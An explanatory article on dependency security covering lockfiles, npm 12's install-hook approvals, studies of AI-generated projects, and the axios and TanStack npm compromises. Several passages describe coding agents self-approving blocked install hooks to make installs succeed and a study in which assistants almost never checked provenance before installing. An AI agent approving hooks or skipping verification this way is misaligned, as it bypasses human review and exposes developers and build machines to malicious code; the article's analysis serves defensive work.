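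The hash in the `integrity` field identifies a release's contents, which a version number doesn't do. pip's *Repeatable Installs* explains that a project that pins versions without hashes has to trust the registry, and the certificates that prove the registry's identity, to deliver the right file. PyPI doesn't let anyone change a file under an existing version number, but a hash stored in the project still helps if attackers break into PyPI itself. A hash can't show that a file is safe, because a release that was already malicious when npm recorded its hash will still match.

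The transitive entries make up most of a typical lockfile. Without a lockfile, the repository has no record of which versions of those packages anyone installed. A team that wants to know whether it installed a malicious release last spring would have to search build logs or individual machines. (npm does keep a hidden lockfile inside `node_modules`, but developers don't normally commit that folder.)

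### Ordinary and strict installs

If the lockfile and the manifest disagree, `npm install` follows the manifest and updates the lockfile. Suppose the locked version is 7.3.0 and a developer changes the range from `^7.0.0` to `^8.0.0`. npm chooses a new version and records it. If the new range is `^7.1.0` instead, npm keeps 7.3.0 because it still falls within the range. With no lockfile, npm chooses every version from scratch and writes a new lockfile, so the installation works and nobody has a reason to notice that the file was missing.

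The stricter command, `npm ci`, stops with an error if the lockfile is missing or doesn't match the manifest, and it never changes either file. It deletes any existing `node_modules` folder before installing, so leftovers from earlier installations can't affect the result.

The Python tool uv creates and updates its lockfile automatically, even when a developer only uses it to run a program. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, the `--locked` option makes uv stop if the lockfile is out of date instead of updating it, while `--frozen` makes uv use the lockfile without checking it against the manifest. If an agent added a package to the manifest but not to the lockfile, `--frozen` would leave the package out, and the error would appear only when the program tried to import it.

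pip writes no lockfile during an ordinary installation. Its closest strict mode is `--require-hashes`, which pip's *Secure installs* describes as all or nothing. Every package, including transitive ones, must appear in the requirements file with an exact pin and a hash, or the installation fails.

| Tool | Ordinary command | Missing or outdated lockfile | Strict command | Missing or outdated lockfile |
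|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `npm install` | Writes or updates it | `npm ci` | Stops |
| uv | `uv run` | Writes or updates it | `uv run --locked` | Stops |
| pip | `pip install -r requirements.txt` | Doesn't use one | The same with `--require-hashes` | Stops if any package lacks an exact pin or a hash |

pip is slowly gaining a proper lockfile. An experimental command, `pip lock`, writes a file called `pylock.toml`, which is only guaranteed to work for the Python version and type of machine that produced it. Version 26.1, released in April 2026, can also install from such a file, but PyPA's *Announcement* warns that the feature may change significantly or disappear.

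### How a project ends up without one

Xie writes that lockfiles "may not be generated or committed" in AI-generated projects. The package managers' documentation confirms several ways this can happen.

The simplest reason applies to assistants that only write text. They can write a manifest from memory, but a lockfile requires the current version of perhaps hundreds of packages and the hash of each file. A model could imitate the format, but an invented hash wouldn't match the downloaded file, and the installation would fail. Leaving the lockfile out is therefore the right choice for a chat assistant. With npm or uv, the developer's first installation creates the file.

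Plain pip doesn't create a lockfile when it installs packages. If an assistant writes a `requirements.txt` that lists package names without versions, the project will have no lockfile until somebody takes a further step, such as running `pip freeze`, which lists the exact version of every installed package. A missing lockfile in a Python project may therefore have more to do with pip than with the assistant.

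npm's settings can also prevent a lockfile. If a project sets `package-lock` to false, npm neither reads nor writes the file. Installing with `--no-save` leaves both the manifest and the lockfile unchanged, so an agent that tried out a package this way would have working code on its own machine and a missing package everywhere else.

npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer honours `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, an older kind of lockfile (Nesbitt, 2026, *this week in package management*). A project that had committed only that file has no effective lockfile under npm 12 until somebody renames it to `package-lock.json`.

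Other causes are plausible, but the documentation shows only that the tools allow them, not that agents run into them. An agent may install a package and then commit the source code and `package.json` but not the lockfile. The project's ignore rules may tell Git to leave the lockfile out. An agent that hits a version conflict may delete the lockfile, as human developers sometimes do, and npm would then choose every version again.

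Using two package managers can also leave a project with two lockfiles. If an agent runs npm in a project whose developers use Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, npm normally writes a `package-lock.json` next to the existing `yarn.lock`. When both files are present, npm uses its own and Yarn uses `yarn.lock`. The project appears to be locked, but its developers and its agent can have different versions installed.

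### Generated projects on clean machines

Two University of Missouri studies tested whether AI-generated projects work on a machine that has only the dependencies the projects declare. Neither study counted lockfiles, but the results are relevant to them.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave 100 prompts to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Every prompt asked for a manifest with all dependencies and versions. The researchers installed each of the 300 projects on a freshly reset Ubuntu machine and counted it as reproducible only if it ran without changes. They also measured the ratio of packages used to packages declared in each project, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of numbers.

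| Language | Projects | Ran without changes | Packages per declared package (text) | Packages per declared package (chart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 120 | 107 (89.2%) | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| JavaScript | 105 | 65 (61.9%) | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Java | 75 | 33 (44.0%) | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| All | 300 | 205 (68.3%) | 13.5 | Not given |

The success rates are a poor measure of dependency problems. Of the 95 projects that failed, 50 had bugs in the code and only 10 failed because of a missing dependency. A lockfile wouldn't normally have helped those 10, because package managers build it from the manifest. A package the agent leaves out of the manifest will also be missing from the lockfile, unless another package depends on it.

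The paper's best-known result is the 13.5-fold growth from declared to runtime dependencies. This number matches the unweighted average of the three language figures in the text, but the chart's figures average about 4.3. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact size of the growth is uncertain. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the chart's 1.0 for JavaScript may be so low because their analysis captured only direct dependencies.

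In one example, a machine-learning project declared three packages (scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib) but loaded 52 when it ran. A manifest normally lists only direct dependencies, and the lockfile records the rest. The agent's one real omission was NumPy, which the program imported directly. The paper presents the gap between 3 and 52 as a failure by the model, but it is better understood as an estimate of how many packages go unrecorded in a project without a lockfile.

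The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of projects with incomplete manifests, 13% in one place and 4.3% in another. The lower figure is probably right, because the breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 projects, which is 4.3% of 300.

### The larger study of 2026

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, October 2026) reports a larger experiment with newer versions of the same three products. Vangala and Malik gave each product 50 tasks, such as analyzing a spreadsheet file or encrypting a document, in each of four languages, which made 600 runs. They repeated Claude Code's 200 runs twice more, for a total of 1,000. If a project failed, the agent saw the error message and could try to repair the project up to ten times.

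For each project that eventually ran, the researchers compared three lists: the packages the agent first declared, the packages on the machine after installation, and the packages the program loaded when run. They got the last list by recording every file the program opened. In the prompt, they asked the agent for every direct and transitive dependency with an exact version, which amounted to writing most of a lockfile by hand.

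After repairs, at least 94% of projects ran for every agent in every language. First attempts varied much more. Claude Code's first attempt succeeded in 96% of JavaScript tasks but only 18% of Java tasks, and Gemini's succeeded in 32% of Python tasks. In the earlier study, the success rates were 80% for Claude Code in Java and 100% for Gemini in Python.

The tasks and models changed between the studies, so the drop doesn't show that the agents got worse. The prompt may be partly responsible, because an agent that writes exact versions of transitive packages from memory has more chances to combine incompatible ones. Such combinations were the main cause of failure when Wang and colleagues asked models for versions in import comments. Vangala and Malik planned a second version of the prompt without this request but left the comparison to future work.

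The next table compares the agents' first manifests with the packages the programs loaded. The last column gives the number of packages installed per declared package.

| Language | Declared packages that the program loaded | Loaded packages that the agent had declared | Installed per declared package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 94% | 71% | 2.1 |
| Java | 94% | 65% | 4.0 |
| JavaScript | 41% | 26% | 11.4 |
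| C++ | 5% | 73% | About 1 |

The C++ row is unreliable because many C++ libraries are built into the finished program, leaving no separate file to detect. For JavaScript, the paper also reports that 49% of declared packages went unused and 62% of loaded packages were undeclared. These error rates are lower than one would expect from the table because they include projects that neither declared nor loaded any packages, apparently about a sixth of the JavaScript total.

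Most of the packages missing from the manifests seem to have been transitive dependencies. The three most often missing from Python manifests were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, which pip installs automatically with pandas. The programs still ran because the package manager installed the packages the agent had left out.

The agents didn't follow the prompt, but for JavaScript the prompt conflicts with normal practice, because transitive packages belong in `package-lock.json`. The researchers looked only at the dependencies in `package.json`, so an agent that ran `npm install` and left a complete lockfile would have scored as badly as one that left none. The 62% therefore doesn't measure the share of projects without a lockfile.

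Vangala and Malik warn that security scans never examine undeclared packages. This is true of scanners that read only the manifest, but those that read the lockfile or the installed files can find such packages. A missing lockfile therefore makes the problem worse.

The researchers identified in advance some tasks that a program could do with only its language's standard library. Claude Code declared at least one outside package in about 92% of these tasks, averaged across the four languages. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript. The prompt may have raised these rates because it asked for a dependency file and an explanation of the dependencies, which an agent might take as a sign that the program should have some.

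The most common unused package in the JavaScript projects was yargs, which reads command-line options. In the traces, 46 projects declared it but never loaded it. Gemini probably wrote most of these projects, because its JavaScript programs loaded only 4% of the packages they declared. Programs usually load a package like yargs as soon as they start, so either Gemini routinely adds it without using it or the tracing failed to record it loading.

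Claude Code never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts at a task, in any language. Across three attempts at a Python task, it named an average of 5.5 different packages in total, and only 0.2 of those appeared in all three. So if a developer has the agent regenerate a project instead of editing it, the old lockfile and any review of its contents no longer apply.

### The missing count

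None of these studies shows how often lockfiles are missing. Twist and Zhang's study of agents' pull requests doesn't either, because it excluded lockfiles.

Lockfile problems should be fairly easy to count. The vibe-coded applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* would be a good sample, since 96% are web applications, mostly in JavaScript and related languages. A researcher could check whether each manifest has a lockfile, whether it has two competing ones, and whether the lockfile still matches the manifest. Running the same checks on similar projects that people wrote without AI would show whether AI makes a difference.

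Strict installs, which can reveal a missing lockfile, mostly run in continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a project automatically after each change. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) found CI files in 43.6% of 335 vibe-coded repositories, compared with 91.9% of very popular projects. More than half of the vibe-coded projects therefore lacked the service where strict installs usually run. Small human-written projects may often lack CI too, so the comparison with very popular projects probably exaggerates the effect of vibe coding.

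Developers can usually create a missing lockfile later. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tried this on repositories without one and succeeded for more than 96% of those written in Rust. Most failures involved old dependencies that the registry had since removed or renamed. The success rate was lower for Python, whose projects use many different build tools. But a lockfile created later records the versions that the package manager chooses at that time, so it can't show which versions the project installed before.

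### What a lockfile doesn't fix

A lockfile preserves the first set of versions, even if one of them is malicious. If an agent had added axios to a project during the three hours when the malicious release was available, the lockfile would have recorded that release and its hash. `npm ci` would then have installed it on every colleague's machine until npm removed the release.

Known-vulnerable versions can last much longer because registries generally don't remove them. Most of the vulnerable versions that agents chose in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* already had a patched release. If the manifest's version range allows the patched release, a fresh installation without a lockfile normally installs it, while an installation from the lockfile keeps the flaw. Strict commands don't catch this. Astral states that new releases never make a uv lockfile outdated, so a two-year-old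 file can pass the `--locked` check. To get the patched version, somebody has to run `uv lock --upgrade` or an equivalent command.

uv is testing a partial remedy for malicious releases. If a developer turns it on, uv compares the locked packages with a public database of known malware and stops the installation if it finds a match. This check doesn't cover ordinary vulnerabilities, and it can't recognize a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

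Libraries are different because npm doesn't publish their `package-lock.json`. Authors could once get around this by publishing an `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, but npm 12 ignores that file inside dependencies too. npm instead recommends including the dependencies themselves in the published package. A lockfile can also hide problems from a library's developers, because their tests use the locked versions while their users get newer releases. The users may therefore be the first to encounter a change that breaks the library.

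Lockfiles also leave out software that doesn't come from the package registry. In Vangala and Malik's experiment, 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++ failed because the project needed a system library, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, that wasn't already on the machine. Python projects can have the same problem. The package opencv-python needs a graphics library that pip doesn't install, so a complete Python lockfile wouldn't be enough to run it on a minimal server.

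Finally, people may not read lockfiles. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a 519-line file. A reviewer who sees one new line in the manifest and several hundred in the lockfile is likely to look only at the manifest, even though npm's documentation lists readable changes among the benefits of a lockfile.

That is risky, because a strict install downloads what the lockfile lists. A change to a transitive package's version may appear only in the lockfile. If somebody changed both the download address and the hash in an entry, npm would fetch a different file while the manifest stayed the same. npm 12 appears to limit this by default by blocking package files from servers other than the configured registry. It would still accept a harmful version published on the registry itself if that version fell within the allowed range.

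## Install hooks and who reviews them

A lockfile fixes which packages npm installs, but those packages can still run commands during installation. Xie lists unreviewed install hooks among the faults of AI-generated projects. The hook may be in a dependency, in which case it can run on the computer of anyone who installs the project. Or the assistant may write a hook into the project's own `package.json`, such as a `postinstall` script that creates a settings file. That hook runs for people who work on the project, and if the developer publishes the project as a package, it may also run for the package's users.

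A hook the assistant wrote is easier to review than a dependency's hook because it appears in the proposed code, usually as a single line. A dependency's hook is inside a package the developer has probably never opened, and that package may be a transitive dependency whose name appears only in the lockfile.

### What hooks are for and what they can reach

Bun is an alternative to npm and Node.js. Its *Lifecycle scripts* page describes a typical legitimate hook, in which the package node-sass uses `postinstall` to build a program for the user's machine.

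A package can trigger compilation without declaring an install hook. If it contains a build instructions file called `binding.gyp` and has no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm runs the build tool node-gyp automatically. The lockfile doesn't flag these packages as having install hooks, according to npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the design proposal behind the new policy in npm 12. Searching a lockfile for the flag therefore misses these packages.

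Fewer packages now need to compile anything on the user's machine. The build tools esbuild and Rollup and the image library sharp, for example, publish ready-made programs for each platform as separate packages. The proposal says that packages that still require hooks are a small and shrinking minority, but it gives no count and lists better data as an open question. Bun's documentation still names esbuild and sharp as packages whose hooks a project may need, even though both publish ready-made programs.

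A hook normally has the same access to files as the person who runs the installation, so it can read source code, saved passwords and any credentials stored in that person's account. *RIP post/preinstall scripts*, a blog post by the security company Semgrep, mentions cloud credentials, deployment tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. If npm is run as root, the account with full control of a machine, it runs hooks as the owner of the working directory instead. In a container (an isolated environment for running programs), that owner is often also root.

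Hooks also make a wrong package name more dangerous. According to npm's proposal, a developer who mistypes a name runs the wrong package's hook before noticing the mistake, whereas a package without a hook does nothing until a program imports it. The same is true when an assistant suggests a wrong name.

### Installation code in Python, Rust and Go

When pip can't find a suitable wheel for a Python package, it may download the source distribution and run its build code, which can be an ordinary Python program such as `setup.py`. Wheels normally run nothing during installation, but *Install script allowlists* (2026), a comparison of package managers, reports that before pip 25.0 a malicious wheel could overwrite part of pip itself and so run code at the end of the installation.

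pip has no list of packages that may run build code. It has a global option, `--only-binary :all:`, which refuses every source distribution, and a developer can then make exceptions with `--no-binary`. uv can refuse source builds for all packages or for particular ones.

An old exact pin can make a source build more likely. If an assistant pins a version from 2023 and the developer uses a newer version of Python, the maintainers may never have published a compatible wheel. Without one, pip has to build the package from source, if a source distribution exists.

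Rust's Cargo runs a dependency's build script whenever it compiles that dependency, and developers can't turn the script off. Go compiles downloaded code without running it, unless somebody uses a command such as `go run`, `go test` or `go generate`. Unreviewed installation code is therefore a much smaller problem in Go than in npm, Python or Rust.

### What npm 12 blocks

npm 12 came out on July 8, 2026, as Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. Besides the three install hooks of direct and transitive dependencies, it blocks the automatic node-gyp builds. For dependencies that come from a Git repository or a local folder instead of the registry, it also blocks a fourth script, `prepare`.

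The release also blocks downloads of dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the developer permits them. GitHub explains that a Git dependency could contain an npm settings file that replaced the Git program with another one. The replacement would run even if the developer had turned off all scripts.

The project's approvals are in a field of `package.json` called `allowScripts`:

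```json
"allowScripts": {
  "sharp@0.34.5": true,
  "core-js": false
}
```

Here npm may run the hooks of sharp 0.34.5 but will never run those of core-js. The command `npm approve-scripts` writes the approvals and by default ties each one to the installed version. The hooks of a later sharp version don't run until somebody approves that version.

These exact approvals have the same drawback as exact version pins. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, a guide from the maker of a website-building system, warns that an approval stops working as soon as a developer updates the package. npm doesn't accept ranges such as `sharp@^0.34.0`, so the guide recommends approving packages by name alone if the project will keep updating them.

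Approving a package's install hooks by name saves work, but the approval also covers future releases. Suppose an assistant adds a package with a caret range, nobody commits a lockfile, and the project approves the package's hooks by name. If an attacker publishes a malicious version within that range, the next fresh install will download it and run its hook without further approval. Approving only an exact version would have blocked the hook, though the malicious version would still be on the machine.

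Approvals also depend on the lockfile. A package can claim another package's name in its own manifest, so npm's proposal checks approvals against the identity the resolver recorded. Some older lockfiles lack the download addresses npm needs for this check. `npm approve-scripts` then approves the package by name and prints a warning, and npm recommends refreshing the lockfile to restore exact approvals.

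### Hooks in the generated project

The policy covers only dependencies. If a developer downloads a project and runs `npm install` in its folder, npm 12 still runs the project's own hooks. npm's proposal leaves these hooks out because "they are under the developer's direct control". This is less true when the developer vibe-coded the project and may never have read `package.json`, or when they downloaded someone else's project.

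| Hook | When it can run | Before npm 12 | npm 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a dependency | Somebody installs the project's dependencies | Runs | Skipped until approved |
| In the project's own manifest | Somebody runs `npm install` in the project folder | Runs | Runs |
| In the same project after publication | Somebody installs it from the registry as a dependency | Runs | Skipped until approved |

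An agent that writes a `postinstall` script and then runs `npm install` therefore runs its own hook without needing approval. If the agent already had permission to run any command, this gives it no new power on that machine. But the hook stays in the project and will also run on colleagues' computers and build servers, where the agent may have no access.

npm ignores `allowScripts` in a dependency's manifest, so a published package can't approve its own hooks for its users. A shared project can include approvals, however. Anyone who downloads it and installs its dependencies accepts the approvals in its `package.json`, whether a developer or an agent added them.

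Many generated packages need no install hook. npm's documentation recommends `prepare` instead for tasks such as converting TypeScript into JavaScript. npm runs `prepare` before the author publishes the package, so users receive the finished files and don't need an install script. Reviewers therefore have reason to question a `postinstall` script in a generated library. Such a script is also unreliable, because npm 12 won't run it for users who haven't approved it.

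### Older versions of npm

npm 11 still runs dependencies' hooks, but from version 11.16.0 it warns about packages that nobody has reviewed, which gives developers time to prepare for the change. Under the plan in npm's proposal, version 11 also obeys explicit denials, so it would skip the hooks of core-js in the example above. It would run those of any package missing from the list.

Two people working on the same project can therefore have different protection. Many developers get npm with Node.js, and the release notes for Node.js 26.7.0, from summer 2026, list npm 11.19.0. About a month after npm 12 came out, anyone who installed that release without updating npm separately still ran every unlisted hook. The same would apply to a coding agent in a container built from that release.

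### Who gives the approval

npm's documentation doesn't require a person to approve install hooks, and it describes no confirmation prompt. `npm approve-scripts` accepts package names as arguments, and `--all` approves every waiting package at once. An agent that can run commands or edit `package.json` can therefore approve hooks for the packages it has just chosen. The entry in `package.json` records only a package, usually a version, and `true`, so reviewers can see the approval in the proposed change but can't tell from it whether anyone read the hook.

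Agents probably have a reason to approve hooks. If npm skips the hook that compiles a package, the installation succeeds, but the program may fail when it tries to use the missing compiled code. An agent trying to make the program run can fix this by approving the hook. This follows from how the tools work, but the documentation can't show how often agents do it.

People may not review hooks carefully either. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* predicts "approval fatigue", in which developers approve everything because the warnings annoy them or delay their work. It advises against `--all`, which doesn't show what each script does. Packages the project has explicitly denied stay blocked even with `--all`.

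Reviewers also have to read more than the warning to understand a hook. In Checkmarx's example, npm 12 prints the blocked command, which would expose a crude attack, but a command such as `node install.js` reveals almost nothing. The reviewer has to open that file, which npm has already downloaded into `node_modules`, and may find that it loads others. Repeating this for every new version is a lot of work, which makes it tempting to approve the package by name.

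npm 12 doesn't stop an installation because of an unreviewed hook. A team that wants that can turn on a setting called `strict-allow-scripts`, which makes the installation fail before any script runs. Checkmarx recommends it for automatic builds, where nobody may notice a warning. There is also an option in the other direction, `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, which runs every hook, including those the project has denied.

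### pnpm and Bun

Other JavaScript package managers blocked dependencies' hooks before npm did. pnpm has done so by default since version 10, released in January 2025. Its current default is stricter than npm's. According to pnpm's *Build Settings*, an installation fails if any dependency has an unreviewed hook.

| Package manager | Unreviewed hook in a dependency | Where approvals are stored | Approval of one version only |
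|---|---|---|---|
| npm 11.16 and later 11.x releases | Runs, with a warning | `package.json` | Yes |
| npm 12 | Skipped, with a notice | `package.json` | Yes, by default |
| pnpm 11 and later | Skipped, and the installation fails | `pnpm-workspace.yaml` | Yes, if the developer specifies it |
| Bun | Skipped, unless the package is on Bun's own list | `package.json` | No, approvals are by name |

pnpm has an interactive approval prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that a person answers it. pnpm's documentation says that the prompt needs an interactive terminal, but anyone who names the packages or adds `--all` can skip it. During an installation, pnpm also adds each unreviewed package to its settings file with a note to choose `true` or `false`, and an agent can edit that file. The failed installation makes it harder to overlook a hook. It also gives an agent a stronger reason to approve one,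 since it can't finish the installation otherwise.

Bun avoids many of these interruptions with a built-in list of popular packages whose hooks it runs without asking. The list has about 400 packages, according to npm's proposal. It covers only packages from the npm registry, so Bun won't automatically run hooks from a local folder just because it has the same name as a listed package.

However, a malicious release of any listed package could run its hook without the project's approval in every Bun project that installs it. A project can replace the list with its own, or turn it off with an empty list. If a developer, or an assistant trying to fix one package, adds even one entry to the project's own list, the built-in list stops applying and other packages the project relies on may stop building.

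### Whether assistants check before installing

The best evidence on what assistants do before an installation comes from *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026), which tested whether they look at evidence of where a project came from, a different check from reviewing install hooks. Shan preregistered the design and used six research-software projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. In each trial, an assistant received a copy of one project and a request to install it.

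Each project had nine copies. One was unmodified, and seven contained evidence about the software's origin: a cryptographic signature, a signed build record, an inventory of components, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. In two of the seven, the wrong identity had signed the material. The ninth copy reproduced contradictions from the project's own metadata. Shan judged the assistants by records of the files they opened and the commands they ran, and ignored their accounts of what they had checked.

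| Model | Trials | Opened the evidence before deciding | Verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Main study | 1,920 | 9 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows show supplementary trials with stronger models. These trials used only the unmodified copies and the copies with every type of valid evidence. Shan planned 216 of them and ran 194, because the study reached its $100 spending limit. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing and cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Claude Sonnet 5.

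The overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on the mix of models. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the main study. It averaged about two steps per trial, so it hardly looked at the projects. Claude Sonnet 5 opened the evidence in nine of its trials (2.5%). In three of those, it never reached the installation because it ran out of steps or produced unusable output. The finding that no assistant verified anything is firmer, because it held for all six models.

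Half of the trials included an approval step, but it made no measurable difference. A script granted all 4,498 requests in the main study, so the result shows only that having to ask for permission didn't make assistants more careful. A person might have refused some requests or asked for a check.

The trials also took place in containers without internet access, and 1,214 of the 1,779 installation commands in the whole study failed, mostly because the projects needed packages that weren't in the containers. Shan recorded the decision to install, so the failures don't invalidate the counts. But a request to install one named project from a local copy is different from ordinary programming, in which an agent adds several packages from a registry while building something else.

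The audit didn't measure whether assistants read install hooks, but assistants that ignored evidence they were given seem unlikely to open a dependency's installation script unless told to. A valid signature shows who published a package but not what its hooks do.

Most of the projects in Shan's data were Python packages that the assistants had to install from source, which can run build code. Shan has published logs of the files the assistants opened, so another researcher could count how often they read `setup.py` or a similar file before installing.

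Shan also cites a study by Bagmar and Saraf on misleading setup instructions. It found that whether an agent notices an attack during installation depends on both the model and the program that runs it.

### Code that runs without a hook

Blocking install hooks doesn't stop code that runs when a program, test or build tool imports the package. An agent often runs the program and its tests within minutes of installation, so blocking hooks may only briefly delay malicious code in a package that the project uses straight away. It helps more with packages that no program imports, such as the dependency that attackers added to the malicious axios release only for its hook.

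Blocking install hooks helps even less with commands that download a package and run it immediately, such as npm's `npx`. npm 12 blocks hooks there too, unless the developer allows them, but `npx` then starts the package's main program, which can do anything a hook could. The unpinned MCP setups in *Scanning the Harness* typically used this kind of command.

A project's settings files can also run code, and turning off install scripts doesn't necessarily stop that code. pnpm's option to ignore all scripts doesn't affect `.pnpmfile.mjs`, a JavaScript file that changes how pnpm installs packages. The tool manager mise can run commands from a project's settings when somebody enters the folder in a terminal, though it first asks whether to trust the file. Some code editors can run tasks when a developer opens a project, and some coding agents can run commands from a project's settings at set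 points in their work.

An assistant can write or change any of these files. A reviewer who checks only `package.json` for hooks will miss them, and they are easy to mistake for harmless preferences. A setting that starts a program deserves the same review as a `postinstall` script, because the program can run on the same machines with the same access.

Packages can now also ship instructions for coding agents, which pnpm calls "agent skills". Since version 12.11.0, pnpm can place these skills in the folders where agents look for them, but only after somebody approves them. A project can allow a package's skills while blocking its install hooks, or the reverse. A harmful skill wouldn't need an install hook, because an agent that followed it could run harmful commands itself.

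## How a malicious release reaches a project

An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a package still has to wait for somebody to install it. The release harms a particular project only if five conditions hold together:

- The registry still offers the malicious version.
- A version specifier accepts it, either in the project's manifest or in the manifest of one of its dependencies.
- No lockfile excludes it, or the install command doesn't enforce the lockfile.
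- A person, an agent or an automated build installs packages while the version is available.
- The malicious code runs, through an install hook or when a program loads the package.

*The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise* (Nassri, 2026) lists similar conditions for the axios attack of March 31, 2026. A project avoids compromise if any one of them is not met. An assistant that writes a loose specifier and leaves no lockfile meets two of these conditions in advance, perhaps months before anyone publishes a malicious release. Whether the project is then compromised depends largely on timing.

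### Daily builds with and without a lockfile

Suppose a malicious version of a package stays on the registry for *w* hours within a single day. Two projects depend on the package and specify a version range that accepts that version. Its malicious code runs as soon as npm installs it.

The first project has no lockfile. Its CI service builds it *k* times a day, at random times and on clean machines, and npm resolves the versions again for each build. The chance that at least one build installs the malicious version is `1 − (1 − w/24)^k`.

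The second project builds just as often but has a lockfile and installs with `npm ci`. Its developers update the lockfile once a week, at a random time. The builds can't pick up a new version by themselves, so the project is at risk only if the update falls within those *w* hours. A week has 168 hours, so the chance of that is `w/168`.

| Time the release is available | No lockfile, 1 build a day | No lockfile, 4 builds | No lockfile, 10 builds | Lockfile, any number of builds |
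|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 41.4% | 73.7% | 1.8% |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 93.8% | 99.9% | 7.1% |

With a three-hour window and four builds a day, the project without a lockfile is about 23 times as likely to install the malicious version as the project with one, because npm selects new versions for the unlocked project 28 times a week instead of once. If a bot updated the lockfile every day and merged the change without review, the locked project's chance would rise to 12.5%, the same as for an unlocked project with one daily build.

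These chances assume that an attack on one of the project's packages has already happened, and don't measure how often such attacks happen. Real builds also cluster in working hours, and a build server that reuses packages from an earlier run chooses versions less often than the example assumes.

### The axios releases of March 31

The attackers took over the npm account of axios's main maintainer. According to Huntress' *axios npm Compromise*, they posed as a company founder and persuaded him to install malware during a video call. Microsoft (2026) and Google's report *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

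According to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and a second malicious version, 0.30.4, at 01:00. Both depended on a new package, `plain-crypto-js`, which contained the malicious code. npm disabled that package at 03:25 and removed the two axios versions about 15 minutes later. Version 1.14.1 could therefore install the malicious code for about three hours, and 0.30.4 for just under two and a half.

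It was Monday evening in New York, Tuesday morning in Tokyo and the middle of the night in Berlin. Few European developers would have been typing `npm install`, but scheduled builds would still have been running.

Any caret range that started at an earlier 1.x version accepted 1.14.1. Nassri found such ranges in many well-known tools. For example, the website builder Gatsby used the range `^1.6.4`, and the build system Nx depended on axios indirectly through ranges such as `^1.2.0`. The other rows of the table follow from npm's rules for version ranges.

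| Specifier for axios | Result of a fresh install during the attack |
|---|---|
| `*` or `latest` | 1.14.1, malicious |
| `^1.2.0`, `^1.6.4` or `^1.13.5` | 1.14.1, malicious |
| `~1.14.0` | 1.14.1, malicious |
| `~1.13.5` | A 1.13 release, safe |
| `^0.30.0` | 0.30.4, malicious, from 01:00 |
| `1.14.0` | 1.14.0, safe |

Nassri calls these ranges typical and appropriate for npm packages, and the tools that used them were not themselves malicious.

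An exact pin protected a project only if no other package brought in its own copy of axios. Nassri's example is n8n, a task automation tool, which pinned axios to 1.13.5 but had several dependencies with ranges such as `^1.10.0`. Nassri writes that those ranges would have selected 1.14.1. That may overstate the danger to n8n, because npm normally reuses a copy it has already chosen that satisfies the range, and 1.13.5 satisfies `^1.10.0`.

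A lockfile from before the attack protected existing projects if their builds used `npm ci` or an equivalent, but it didn't cover tools that developers downloaded and ran with `npx`. Even `npx foo@1.2.3` fixes only the version of `foo` and leaves npm to choose the versions of everything `foo` depends on. Nassri describes a build that ran a tool this way, received the malicious dependency through a version range, and contacted the attackers' server. Several MCP servers also had ranges that accepted 1.14.1, so a coding agent could have installed it just by starting one of its own tools.

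Nothing in axios imported `plain-crypto-js`, so only that package's `postinstall` hook set off the malicious code. npm 12, which blocks such hooks by default, was not yet available. SANS, a security training organization, concludes that organizations were safe if they had a lockfile that fixed the axios version or if they blocked install scripts.

Loose specifiers, missing lockfiles and unreviewed hooks therefore all contributed, but a project could have avoided harm by either using a lockfile or reviewing the hooks.

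Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Huntress saw at least 135 computers contact the attackers' servers, but it could see only the machines it monitors. Larsen and colleagues put axios's usual downloads at over 100 million a week, which would be about 1.8 million in three hours. An unknown share of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. Installation didn't always lead to the full attack. Datadog found bugs in the Windows and Linux malware that limited what it could do.

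### TanStack and the Shai-Hulud worm

In the axios attack, the hackers had to trick one maintainer before they could publish a malicious release. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared on npm in September 2025, spreads by itself. It steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's other packages, so each victim who maintains packages can become a source of new malicious releases.

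On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket links the attack to a campaign called "Mini Shai-Hulud".

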